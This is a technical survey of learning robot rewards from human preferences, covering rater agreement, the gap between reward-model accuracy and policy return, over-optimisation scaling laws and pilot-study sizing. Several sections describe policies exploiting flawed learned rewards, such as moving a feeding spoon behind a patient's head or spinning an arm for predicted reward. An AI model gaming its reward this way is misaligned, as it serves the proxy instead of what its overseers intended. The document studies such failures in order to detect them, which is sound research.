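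*Uni-RLHF* (2024) hired about 100 people with no robotics experience to label clips, and measured how often they agreed with an expert when it tested its instructions on a simulated left turn in traffic. Giving them five worked examples and discarding labels from those who did poorly on expert-labelled pairs raised agreement with the expert to 98%. If the remaining mistakes are independent, two such labels agree about 96% of the time. But the filter would also discard labels from careful people who prefer a different way of driving, so part of the 98% may come from removing other opinions.

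### When one person gives all the labels

A small study often has a single rater, who supplies both the training and test labels. The relevant rate is then how often that person gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. The derivation still applies if $p$ is the chance that this person picks the first clip on a given occasion. If the rater repeats 90% of their answers, the ceiling on accuracy lies between 90% and 95%. The first simulation by Richie and colleagues also covers this case, because its two annotators followed the same rule and could equally be one person answering twice.

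Repeat consistency and agreement between raters are linked. Let $p_r$ be rater $r$'s own chance of picking the first clip, and let $p$ be the average over raters. Averaged over raters and pairs, repeat consistency is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[p_r^2 + (1-p_r)^2\right] = A + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_r)\right]$$

The variance measures how much raters differ on the same pair. If raters are interchangeable, the variance is zero and $R = A$. When $R$ exceeds $A$, the gap comes from stable differences between raters, which would remain even if they labelled more carefully.

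If every pair compares a fast gait with a smooth one, and 70% of raters always prefer speed while 30% always prefer smoothness, then each rater is perfectly consistent and $R$ is 1. Two random raters still agree on only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of pairs. A reward model for the whole group can reach 70% accuracy, while a model trained and tested on one person's labels can reach 100%. But if that person prefers smoothness, the same model matches a random rater only 30% of the time. A study with one rater can therefore report high accuracy for a preference that most raters don't share.

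Raters who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are when pairs are repeated, so the repeats should come well after the originals, mixed with new pairs. The clips should also swap sides, because a rater who presses the left key whenever they are unsure will pick the same clip again if the sides stay the same. R2S-Eval ran this swap check on its vision-language models, which kept their choice in 91.5% of swapped pairs and tended to favour the first video when two were nearly equal.

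### Are raters interchangeable?

The ceiling for a group is calculated as if every label came from the same pool of opinion. Some evidence supports this assumption. In *WorldMark*, forty people's rates of agreement with the automatic metric ranged from 81.3% to 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If the 8,000 trials were shared equally, each person expressed about 178 preferences, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The forty people therefore seem to vary no more than they would if they all had the same underlying rate of agreement. *AlignDiff* similarly found no significant difference in average accuracy between men and women, or between evaluators with and without experience of AI.

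Both tests compare averages, which can hide differences between raters. If half the raters ignore the metric on fast clips and the other half ignore it on slow ones, they can all have the same average and still disagree. A stricter test compares $R$ with $A$ on shared pairs. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) comes closer to this by giving its participants the same 20 scenarios to separate personal preference from noise, and it gives less weight to participants with low consistency. However, one answer per scenario can't separate the two. A person with an unusual but firm preference and a person who clicks at random both disagree with the rest, and only repeating the questions would distinguish them.

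Measuring how often raters disagree with a program's reward can't replace this test, because raters who agree with each other may still have a different goal from the program's. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared human ratings of task completion with benchmark scores on 214 clips and found a rank correlation of 0.83. Agreement was weaker on MuJoCo tasks, where speed is hard to judge by eye, and on a humanoid benchmark that rewards upright forward movement even when raters don't consider it walking.

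Several researchers argue that disagreement in subjective tasks is information rather than error. Gooding and Mansoor cite Ovesdotter Alm's 2011 argument that a single correct answer is neither practical nor necessary in such tasks, and that understanding why people differ is more useful. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several reward-learning methods on crowd-sourced labels for control tasks, and none fitted the labels well. The paper suggests that the labels may mix several distinct preferences, although ordinary mistakes could also explain the poor fit.

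In the summarisation study, by contrast, agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons. Discussion would be unlikely to resolve firm differences of taste, so most of the original disagreement probably came from overlooked details or unclear criteria, though some people may just have given way. An even split of votes can also mean either that everyone is nearly indifferent or that two groups strongly hold opposite views. This is one reason Kaufmann and colleagues call agreement a noisy and confounded sign of how strong a preference is.

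If the differences are real, a study can train a separate reward model for each group, but each model then has fewer labels. Suppose one pair in five splits raters 70 to 30 and everyone agrees on the rest. A shared model can match raters' labels at most 94% of the time, so separate models could gain at most six points. If 400 labels were divided between two equal groups, each model would have 200, and accuracy would fall by about four points on the previous section's illustrative learning curve. The 30% minority in this example would supply only about 120 labels, so its model would probably do worse than the shared one on most pairs.

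*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labelling this takes by sharing most of the learning across users. One network first learns from everyone's clips how the robot moves, without using any labels. The system then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels and retraining each group's model. The retraining gives users outside the group a small weight so that a small group's model doesn't overfit. In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels, the resulting policies served users better overall than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. Each label marked a single clip as "good" or "bad" rather than comparing two clips, and someone has to choose the number of groups beforehand. A study with a few hundred labels and no interest in personal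 taste can avoid the problem more easily by stating in the instructions whether speed or smoothness comes first.

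## Does higher held-out accuracy produce a higher return?

Higher held-out accuracy usually goes with a higher return, but there are large exceptions in both directions. One reward model for a simulated arm chose correctly on 97% of held-out pairs, yet the policy trained on it failed nine times out of ten. Held-out pairs resemble the pairs that raters labelled, but policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may be very different from anything the raters labelled.

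Language-model experiments give the best estimate of how closely accuracy and return are related, because they include enough reward models to compare. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and optimised policies against the other nine. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its policy's improvement was 0.75 when optimisation only meant picking the best of several responses, and 0.61 when the policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

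### Why an accurate reward model can mislead a policy

In one task used by Tien and colleagues, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth. In most recorded episodes the spoon approached from the front, and the reward model learned the simpler rule that moving the spoon further back is always better.

Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. Ignoring the other terms, the true score is $-|x|$ and the learned score is $-x$. The two scores are equal in front of the mouth (−20 at 20 cm and −5 at 5 cm), so the error doesn't show up on test pairs from the front. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the true score is −10 but the learned score is +10. A policy trained on the learned score therefore moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

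On Reacher, where an arm should touch a target, the error came from joint speed, which isn't part of the true reward. In the recordings, faster joints coincided with slightly higher reward, so the model gave joint speed a small positive weight. The model had correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target, but the policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in the recordings, so the small weight produced a large predicted reward.

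### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien and colleagues trained these reward models on error-free preferences between whole episodes, then trained policies on the learned rewards for a million steps. The table compares these policies with reference policies trained on the true reward. All results are for 52,326 preferences and are averaged over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Predicted reward, policy from labels | Predicted reward, reference | True return, policy from labels | True return, reference | Success, policy from labels | Success, reference |
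|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −1.4 | −6.3 | −747 | 179 | – | – |

On all four tasks, the reward model scored the failed policy above the successful one. Policy training had worked, since it found behaviour with a higher predicted reward than the reference policy's, but the predicted reward was wrong.

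Increasing the number of preferences helped on some tasks but never closed the gap. Each cell below gives the true return, with the success rate in brackets where the task has one:

| Task | 780 labels | 7,140 labels | 52,326 labels | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −13.3 (4%) | −11.9 (5%) | −42.7 (10%) | −5.6 (83%) |
| Feeding | −153 (6%) | −45 (44%) | −27 (60%) | 129 (99%) |
| Itch scratching | −57 (0%) | −68 (0%) | −47 (1%) | 248 (97%) |
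| Lunar Lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 179 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,627 (40%) | 2,968 (65%) | 1,237 (33%) | 3,447 (86%) |

Test accuracy rose with every increase in labels on the first four tasks. On the feeding task, return and success also rose. On Reacher, the last increase in labels raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the return fell far below its earlier level while success rose slightly. Return and success probably moved in opposite directions because the true reward also penalises large torques, which a fast spin requires.

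When a policy fails, comparing its predicted reward with that of a better reference behaviour shows whether the reward model or policy training is at fault. In Half-Cheetah with 780 labels, the reward model predicted a higher reward for the failed policy than for the reference (1,608 against 1,101), so the reward model was at fault. With 52,326 labels, the reward model ranked the two correctly (191 against 816), but policy training had failed to find the better behaviour. More labels would not fix this, but longer or better-tuned policy training might. A study without a true reward can make the same comparison, using a recorded demonstration as the reference.

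### Changes that accuracy hardly registers

Tien and colleagues also repeated the training with a simulated labeller that mislabelled some close pairs. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, but the policies did far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

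The team then measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two reward functions are equivalent. The result depends on which states are compared. For feeding, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on clean labels on the states used to train the reward model (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the states visited during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). Like the first measurement, held-out accuracy does not test the reward model on the states visited during policy training.

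The choice of inputs affected return much more than accuracy. On Reacher, removing the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy only slightly but improved return greatly. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help on feeding, where the model had misused an input it needed. On itch scratching, the model had all the information it needed to recognise a scratch but never learned to combine it. Adding an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched raised performance sharply.

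However, in another feeding experiment, apparently with a larger reward network, the policy trained on labels succeeded 97% of the time. When the team removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. The reward model can therefore require inputs that the policy does not.

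### Recordings that fit two explanations

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces tasks in which the recordings contain a misleading cue. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water indicates success as reliably as being at the goal does. A reward model can rank these recordings perfectly using only the water, and a policy trained on that model can collect the reward by stopping anywhere.

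The other three tasks change between training and testing. In one, the agent has to fetch a key that is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in testing.

The proposed remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), uses part of the label budget to sort episodes into a ranked list. It picks the episode whose position would tell the reward model most, and a rater compares that episode with a few already in the list. Once the episode has a place, the system derives its preferences against all the others. A list of 30 episodes with no ties gives 435 pairs. The policies then practised in the grid with the learned reward. These are average returns and standard deviations over five runs with the same total number of comparisons:

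| Task | Comparisons | Ordinary training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, with water | 300 | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 300 | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava, with water | 300 | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves in the test | 600 | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 300 | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
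| Go to a door | 600 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had the higher average on every task, but only one difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues attribute the large spread under ordinary training to runs that learned the false goal entirely. In another comparison, 6 of 25 runs failed with ordinary training and 2 of 25 failed with IMPEC. The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for this difference, and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives 0.12. Researchers who train only one policy could easily miss such a failure or mistake it for the normal result.

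Ordinary training needed 1,500 labelled pairs to become as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, but IMPEC used 150 comparisons for sorting in addition to its 150 initial labelled pairs, so it took a fifth of the rater time. Like other methods that sort episodes, IMPEC may be sensitive to rater mistakes.

### A poor fit that led to good play

The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues include the opposite case, in which the agent learned to play well despite a poorly fitted reward model. On Enduro, the reward model's training loss stayed at more than four times the lowest value that the ties in the data allowed, the worst fit of all nine games by that measure.

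Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a single point. The simulated labeller always marked one clip as better, and the model failed to learn many of these differences. But the model learned the events that matter, such as crashes, and its predicted reward correlated highly with the score.

Accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, but the damage to the policy depends on how much worse the wrongly chosen behaviour is. Suppose one model gets 20% of pairs wrong, and the clips in each of those pairs differ by 1 point of true reward. Another model gets only 5% wrong, but the clips in those pairs differ by 100 points. Choosing clips by the first model's scores loses an average of 0.2 points per pair, and choosing by the second model's loses 5. A study can weight mistakes by these differences when the true reward is available.

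The ratio of four also makes the Enduro fit look worse than it may have been. If 10% of labels were ties, the lowest possible loss would be 0.07 and four times that would be 0.28, still well below the 0.69 of a model that guesses. When ties are common, the ratio can make a poor fit look good. With 95% ties, the lowest possible loss is 0.66, and a model that predicts a tie for every pair comes within about 5% of it without learning anything about the game. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with many ties, the loss stayed close to the lowest possible value, but both later produced some of the worst failures.

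### Training a new policy on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while labels were still arriving, even though they had a good reward from the start, which could have made learning easier.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. The model's scores matched the true reward less closely over short stretches than over long ones, and an agent can exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

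The original agents could have found the same loopholes, but once they began to exploit one, the labeller saw clips of the behaviour and marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, though performance sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training, especially with noisy labels. The full 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, less than 1%. They were effective partly because new comparisons kept coming from the agent's current behaviour.

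Freezing a reward model does not always cause a collapse, as Metcalf and colleagues found on Walker and Quadruped. A researcher who reuses one reward model for several policies should still watch clips from each policy, since one that starts differently may exploit a loophole that the first one did not.

### How far to optimise with a given number of labels

When further optimisation raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one, researchers call it over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to fit curves to it. They used a large language-model reward model as the true reward, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller models. They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose identically and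 grows as their choices differ. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true reward gained by reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where it equals $\beta d$. Training past that point makes the policy worse even though its predicted reward keeps rising.

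Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher true reward and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance, and training on the same data four times did not help. This threshold doesn't carry over to other studies, since Kaufmann and colleagues' text reward model reached 71% accuracy with about 580 pairs. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and number of labels. That supports using held-out performance to compare models of the same kind trained on the same kind of data.

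Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the rewards of possible responses as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. It limits the average gain over the starting policy to

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

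Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd, where the expected height of the tallest grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the crowd's size. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and a small $K$ restricts the choice further.

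If $p$ is 1%, the limit is 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons, 3.1 with 6,000 and 3.8 with 60,000. If $K$ is 2, roughly the divergence from picking the best of 19 responses, the limit is 2.0 at all three sizes, and more labels can't raise it. Labels and optimisation therefore have to increase together. When the policy picks the best of $N$ responses, $K$ is close to $\ln N - 1$, so with ten times as many labels it is worth choosing from about ten times as many responses.

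To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a fixed reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons $M$, they trained a smaller reward model, used it to pick the best of $N$ responses, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward at any $N$. For their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well. Both imply that each tenfold increase in labels brings only a modest gain.

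A small control study can use the general pattern but not the numbers. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the gain may therefore come from more varied prompts instead of more labels. None of the labels came from people. The experiments selected among responses from a fixed language model and trained no policy, so they don't cover a robot that learns movements absent from all the recordings. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true reward. A study without a true reward can save the policy at several points during training and ask raters to compare clips from the saved versions, which may show that an earlier version was better.

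### Checks that reveal more than accuracy

The most direct improvement is to measure accuracy on pairs that include clips from the newly trained policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that, for language models, the reward model scores only the current policy's output during training, so accuracy on other material can be misleading. After training, raters should compare new clips with good older ones and with each other, and the study should report accuracy on these pairs separately.

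Suppose a reward model ranks nine old episodes perfectly but ranks the new policy's episode first, when it is actually the worst of the ten. The model gets 36 of the 45 possible pairs right, so its overall accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy on the nine pairs that include the new episode is zero. Labelling 20 such pairs is enough to detect a failure this large, because a model with 90% accuracy on them would get half or more wrong less than once in 100,000 tries.

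Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on test responses written by the starting model did not consistently predict policy quality better than accuracy on a standard mix from many models. Those responses predate training, so they would not show what the policy later learned to exploit. For policies trained with reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs compared a very good response with an average one. A robot study should therefore test whether the reward model can rank competent behaviours, as well as whether it can tell success from obvious failure.

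When the true return is available, researchers can rank episodes by total predicted reward and by true return, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Using whole episodes avoids a weakness of short clips, since small scoring errors can cancel out over an episode, as they did on Qbert. The episodes must again include some from the new policy. In the ten-episode example, the rank correlation is 1.0 for the old episodes and falls to 0.45 when the new one is added.

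A study can use a new round of labels to correct the reward model as well as test it. Under the formula of Gao and colleagues, dividing the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the true reward. At the distance where a single round would peak, the reward is $\beta d$, so two rounds would raise it by a fraction $\ln 2$, or 69%. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

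Tien and colleagues tried repeated labelling, but it failed. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten episodes from the latest policy, had the program compare them with the recorded episodes and with each other, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Test error became very low, but the policies remained poor. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the true reward on their version of Reacher with 700 labels collected during training, although they used short clips and a reward without the torque penalty. If a policy still exploits the reward model after a second round of labels, it is better to examine the model's inputs next, as Tien and colleagues did when they removed irrelevant inputs on Reacher and added the scratch indicator.

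## How large should a pilot study be?

About 800 labels are enough for a useful pilot. They give the agreement rate and held-out accuracy to within about six percentage points and show whether accuracy is still rising, but they can't confirm a gain of one or two points. Researchers should run this pilot on their actual task before paying for most of the labels, because published label counts differ so much between tasks, raters and methods. How well a study can compare the returns of two methods depends mainly on how many policies the researcher trains.

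The pilot in this section is invented. Two raters compare short simulated episodes at 30 seconds per comparison:

| Pairs | Number | Labels per pair | Labels | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 1 | 400 | 3 h 20 min |
| Held-out | 200 | 2 | 400 | 3 h 20 min |
| Total | 600 | – | 800 | 6 h 40 min |

Each rater labels all the held-out pairs and half of the training pairs, in random order so that practice and fatigue affect both sets equally. For simplicity, the arithmetic assumes that raters always choose a side. A real pilot needs some extra pairs to make up for ties and skips.

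Ordinary sample-size formulas work for the held-out set, but the size of the training set has to come from a measured learning curve, because the formulas don't account for how fast a particular network learns. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) cites work in which such formulas failed to predict how much training data a classifier needed.

### How many held-out pairs to label

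Suppose the two raters choose the same side on 150 of the 200 held-out pairs, an agreement rate of 0.75. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.69 to 0.81. For these two values, the formula for the highest possible accuracy ceiling, $(1+\sqrt{2A-1})/2$, gives 0.81 and 0.89. The lowest possible ceiling is the agreement rate, so the true ceiling could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.89. Labelling more pairs twice would narrow this range only partly, because even if the agreement rate were known to be exactly 0.75, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85.

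Suppose also that the reward model trained on all 400 training labels matches a rater's choice on 76% of held-out pairs. The table shows how precise each measurement would be with other numbers of held-out pairs:

| Held-out pairs | 95% interval for agreement | Highest possible ceiling | Margin on accuracy, one label per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.79–0.91 | ±8.4 points |
| 200 | 0.69–0.81 | 0.81–0.89 | ±5.9 points |
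| 400 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.82–0.88 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.83–0.87 | ±2.6 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. With 100 pairs, a measured accuracy of 76% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 68% to 84%, which is too wide a range for most decisions. Going from 200 to 1,000 pairs would take another 6 hours 40 minutes with one label per new pair, which is as long as the whole pilot.

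The second label on each pair also makes the accuracy more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of noise in a language-model test: which questions happen to be in it, and which answer the model happens to give on one attempt. Repeating a question reduces only the second. In a rater study, the pairs correspond to the questions and the raters' labels to the answers. With accuracy $a$, agreement rate $A$, $n$ pairs and $K$ labels per pair, the variance of the measured accuracy is

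$$\frac{1}{n}\left[a(1-a) - \frac{1-A}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\right]$$

Here $(1-A)/2$ is the average variance of a single label around the raters' typical answer for that pair. Adding a second label to each of 200 pairs reduces the margin from 5.9 points to 4.8. Using the same 400 labels on 400 different pairs would reduce it to 4.2. New pairs therefore improve the accuracy estimate more than second labels do, but measuring agreement requires a second label on the same pair. A study that needs a more precise accuracy estimate can keep 200 pairs with two labels and add further pairs with one.

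### Pairs that share episodes

All these margins assume that the held-out pairs are independent, which they aren't if the same episodes appear in many pairs. Suppose the 200 pairs come from only 40 episodes, so that each episode appears in ten pairs on average. If the model overrates one unusual episode, it may get most of that episode's pairs wrong, and one mistake about behaviour is then counted as several errors.

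Each pair then shares an episode with about 18 others. If the model's results on two such pairs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of its accuracy grows by a factor of

$$1 + 18\rho$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 2.8, so the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin widens from 5.9 to 9.9 points.

Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

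In a simulator, the easiest solution is to record 400 separate episodes for the 200 held-out pairs and use each in only one pair, which takes no extra rater time. Two clips from one episode should count as one episode, because they share a policy and a starting state.

When episodes are scarce, as with recordings of human players, the researcher can estimate the margin by resampling. The paper on disposition drift resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. For pairs of clips, the researcher can similarly draw 40 episodes at random with replacement from the original 40, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each labelled pair is then weighted by the number of times its first episode was drawn multiplied by the number of times its second was. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the accuracies gives an interval that accounts for pairs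 sharing episodes.

Episodes that appear in both training and held-out pairs cause a worse problem, because they bias the accuracy upwards. Suppose a researcher forms all 780 pairs from 40 episodes and holds out a random third. Almost every held-out pair then consists of two episodes that also appear in training pairs. A network with enough capacity can memorise roughly where each episode ranks and order the held-out pairs correctly without having learned what makes behaviour good. It will then do much worse on new episodes.

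The researcher should therefore split the episodes first, then form pairs within each group. Splitting after labelling wastes rater time, because pairs with one episode in each group fit neither set. With a third of the episodes held out, that would be 44% of randomly formed pairs.

Preparing the inputs can also leak information. For *LCDB 1.1*, a large database of learning curves, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) fit every scaling step to the training set alone when the purpose is to estimate how much data is needed. Otherwise, the small training sets benefit from data that a small study would not have. A simulated study can relax this slightly and scale the inputs using unlabelled training episodes, which are available however few labels it collects, but it should not use held-out episodes.

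### Extrapolating the learning curve

To measure the learning curve, the researcher shuffles the 400 training pairs, trains separate reward models on the first 50, the first 100, the first 200 and all 400, and tests every model on the same 200 held-out pairs. The researcher then repeats this with new shuffles and averages the errors at each size. *scClassify*, a method for identifying cell types, builds its pilot curve from 20 random splits at each size, and 20 would also be sensible here.

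The averages at 400 labels are less reliable than they look. Every shuffle contains the same 400 pairs, so the repeats differ only in the network's random starting values and don't show what a different set of 400 labels would have given.

Viering and Loog also point out that the best training settings depend on the amount of data, so the researcher should ideally retune them at each training-set size. The pairs for tuning must come out of that training set, so with 50 pairs, the researcher has only those 50 for both fitting and tuning.

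Suppose the average errors are 0.35, 0.30, 0.265 and 0.24. A power law with a floor fits them almost exactly:

$$\text{error} = 0.18 + \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The predicted error at 800 labels is 0.222, so doubling the training set would raise accuracy by 1.8 points, from 76% to 77.8%. The error floor of 0.18 means accuracy would level off at 82%. That ceiling is within the range allowed by the rater agreement rate, so rater disagreement could account for all of the remaining 18% error.

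The close fit is less reassuring than it seems. The formula has three constants, and four points hardly restrict them. Fixing the exponent at other plausible values and refitting the other two constants by least squares gives very different long-range forecasts:

| Exponent | Largest misfit at the four sizes | Floor | Predicted error at 800 labels | Labels needed for 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
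| 0.3 | 0.3 points | 11.0% | 21.4% | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | under 0.1 points | 18.0% | 22.2% | 3,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 points | 21.9% | 23.3% | never |

A misfit of 0.4 points is far too small to detect with 200 held-out pairs. The forecasts for 800 labels differ by only two points, but reaching 80% accuracy could take 11 or 30 hours of labelling, or could be impossible. A pilot of this size can therefore predict the effect of doubling the number of labels once, but little beyond that.

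The predicted gain is more reliable than the predicted accuracy. If the 200 held-out pairs happen to be unusually hard, all four errors rise together, which raises the floor but leaves the differences in error between sizes roughly the same.

A researcher can check the method by leaving out the last point and predicting it from the others. The curve with an exponent of 0.5, fitted to the first three errors, predicts an error of 24.0% at 400 labels, which matches the observed value. The other two exponents predict 23.3% and 24.9%, so the check would reveal a badly wrong formula, but a researcher can't use it to choose among these three exponents.

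The subsets should also grow the way the real study would. If extra labels will come with new episodes, the smaller subsets need fewer episodes as well as fewer pairs. A curve made by removing pairs from a fixed set of episodes shows only how much it helps to compare the same episodes more often.

### How reliable are such forecasts?

The most relevant test comes from medicine. In *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012) fitted 568 power laws to the early parts of 12 learning curves and compared the forecasts with the accuracies later in each curve. Their classifiers sorted either sentences from patient records or waveforms from a standard dataset. The forecasts needed 80 to 560 labels for their average error to fall below one percentage point, depending on the dataset and on how the researchers chose items to label.

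When Figueroa and colleagues chose items at random, the typical forecast error ranged from 0.3 points on the easiest dataset to 1.2 on the hardest. The worst forecast was off by 11 points. Most of the improvement came between 80 and 200 labels. Giving later points on the curve more weight made the forecasts more accurate.

A one-point error is small for a forecast of accuracy, but it is more than half of the 1.8-point gain in the example. Their curves were also much smoother than a small pilot's, because each point on a curve averaged 100 runs and the test sets contained 1,000 to 2,500 items. They warn that their confidence intervals may be too narrow, and they found that fitting a curve needed at least five points. The example has only four sizes, but adding 75, 150 and 300 would bring the number to seven and require only computing time.

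The learning curve may not follow a power law. Viering and Loog report that a power law often fits best when it includes a floor, but that no single formula suits every learner. In one study they review, on 121 datasets, an exponential curve had the lowest error in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. An exponential levels off sooner, so a researcher who wrongly assumes a power law may overestimate the gains from more data. The developers of *scClassify* found that a single power law fitted poorly in some cases with little data, and used separate curves for small and large samples.

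Some learning curves get worse as data are added. Yan and colleagues measured thousands of curves on 72 curated datasets, with 25 repeats at each size. In about 14% of the curves, the error rose somewhere or the improvement failed to slow down steadily, by a statistically significant amount. This happened in 28% of the curves for multilayer perceptrons, the simple networks that most studies use to learn rewards from positions and velocities. Power laws fitted such curves badly, and typical squared errors were more than ten times as large where the error rose.

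Yan and colleagues largely solved the problem for these networks by standardising the inputs, so that each had a mean of zero and the same spread. They traced some of the bumps that appeared in the curves with unscaled inputs to an interaction between the training-set size and the batch size, the number of examples the network processes at once. A researcher should therefore standardise joint angles and speeds before training, plot the curve before fitting anything to it, and check the training settings if the curve has a bump.

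Researchers should interpret a curve more cautiously if an algorithm selected the pairs. Viering and Loog note that active learning, in which the model helps choose what to label, often produces curves that rise and then fall. A random subset of the selected pairs also differs from what the algorithm would have selected with a smaller budget. The held-out pairs should be a random sample of the behaviour that matters, however the training pairs were chosen.

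### Confirming a small gain

Suppose the researcher buys the extra 400 training labels and wants to confirm that accuracy has risen by 1.8 points. The best design tests the old and new reward models on the same held-out pairs. Only the discordant pairs, which exactly one model gets right, affect the comparison, and these are a minority.

If 10% of pairs are discordant, a gain of 1.8 points means that in 1,000 pairs the new model wins about 59 of the discordant ones and loses 41. To detect a gain of $\delta$ when a share $q$ of the pairs is discordant, the study needs about

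$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,q}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.10}{0.018^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

held-out pairs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. This is Miller's sample-size formula applied to right and wrong answers. Testing each model on its own set of pairs would take about 8,600 pairs per model.

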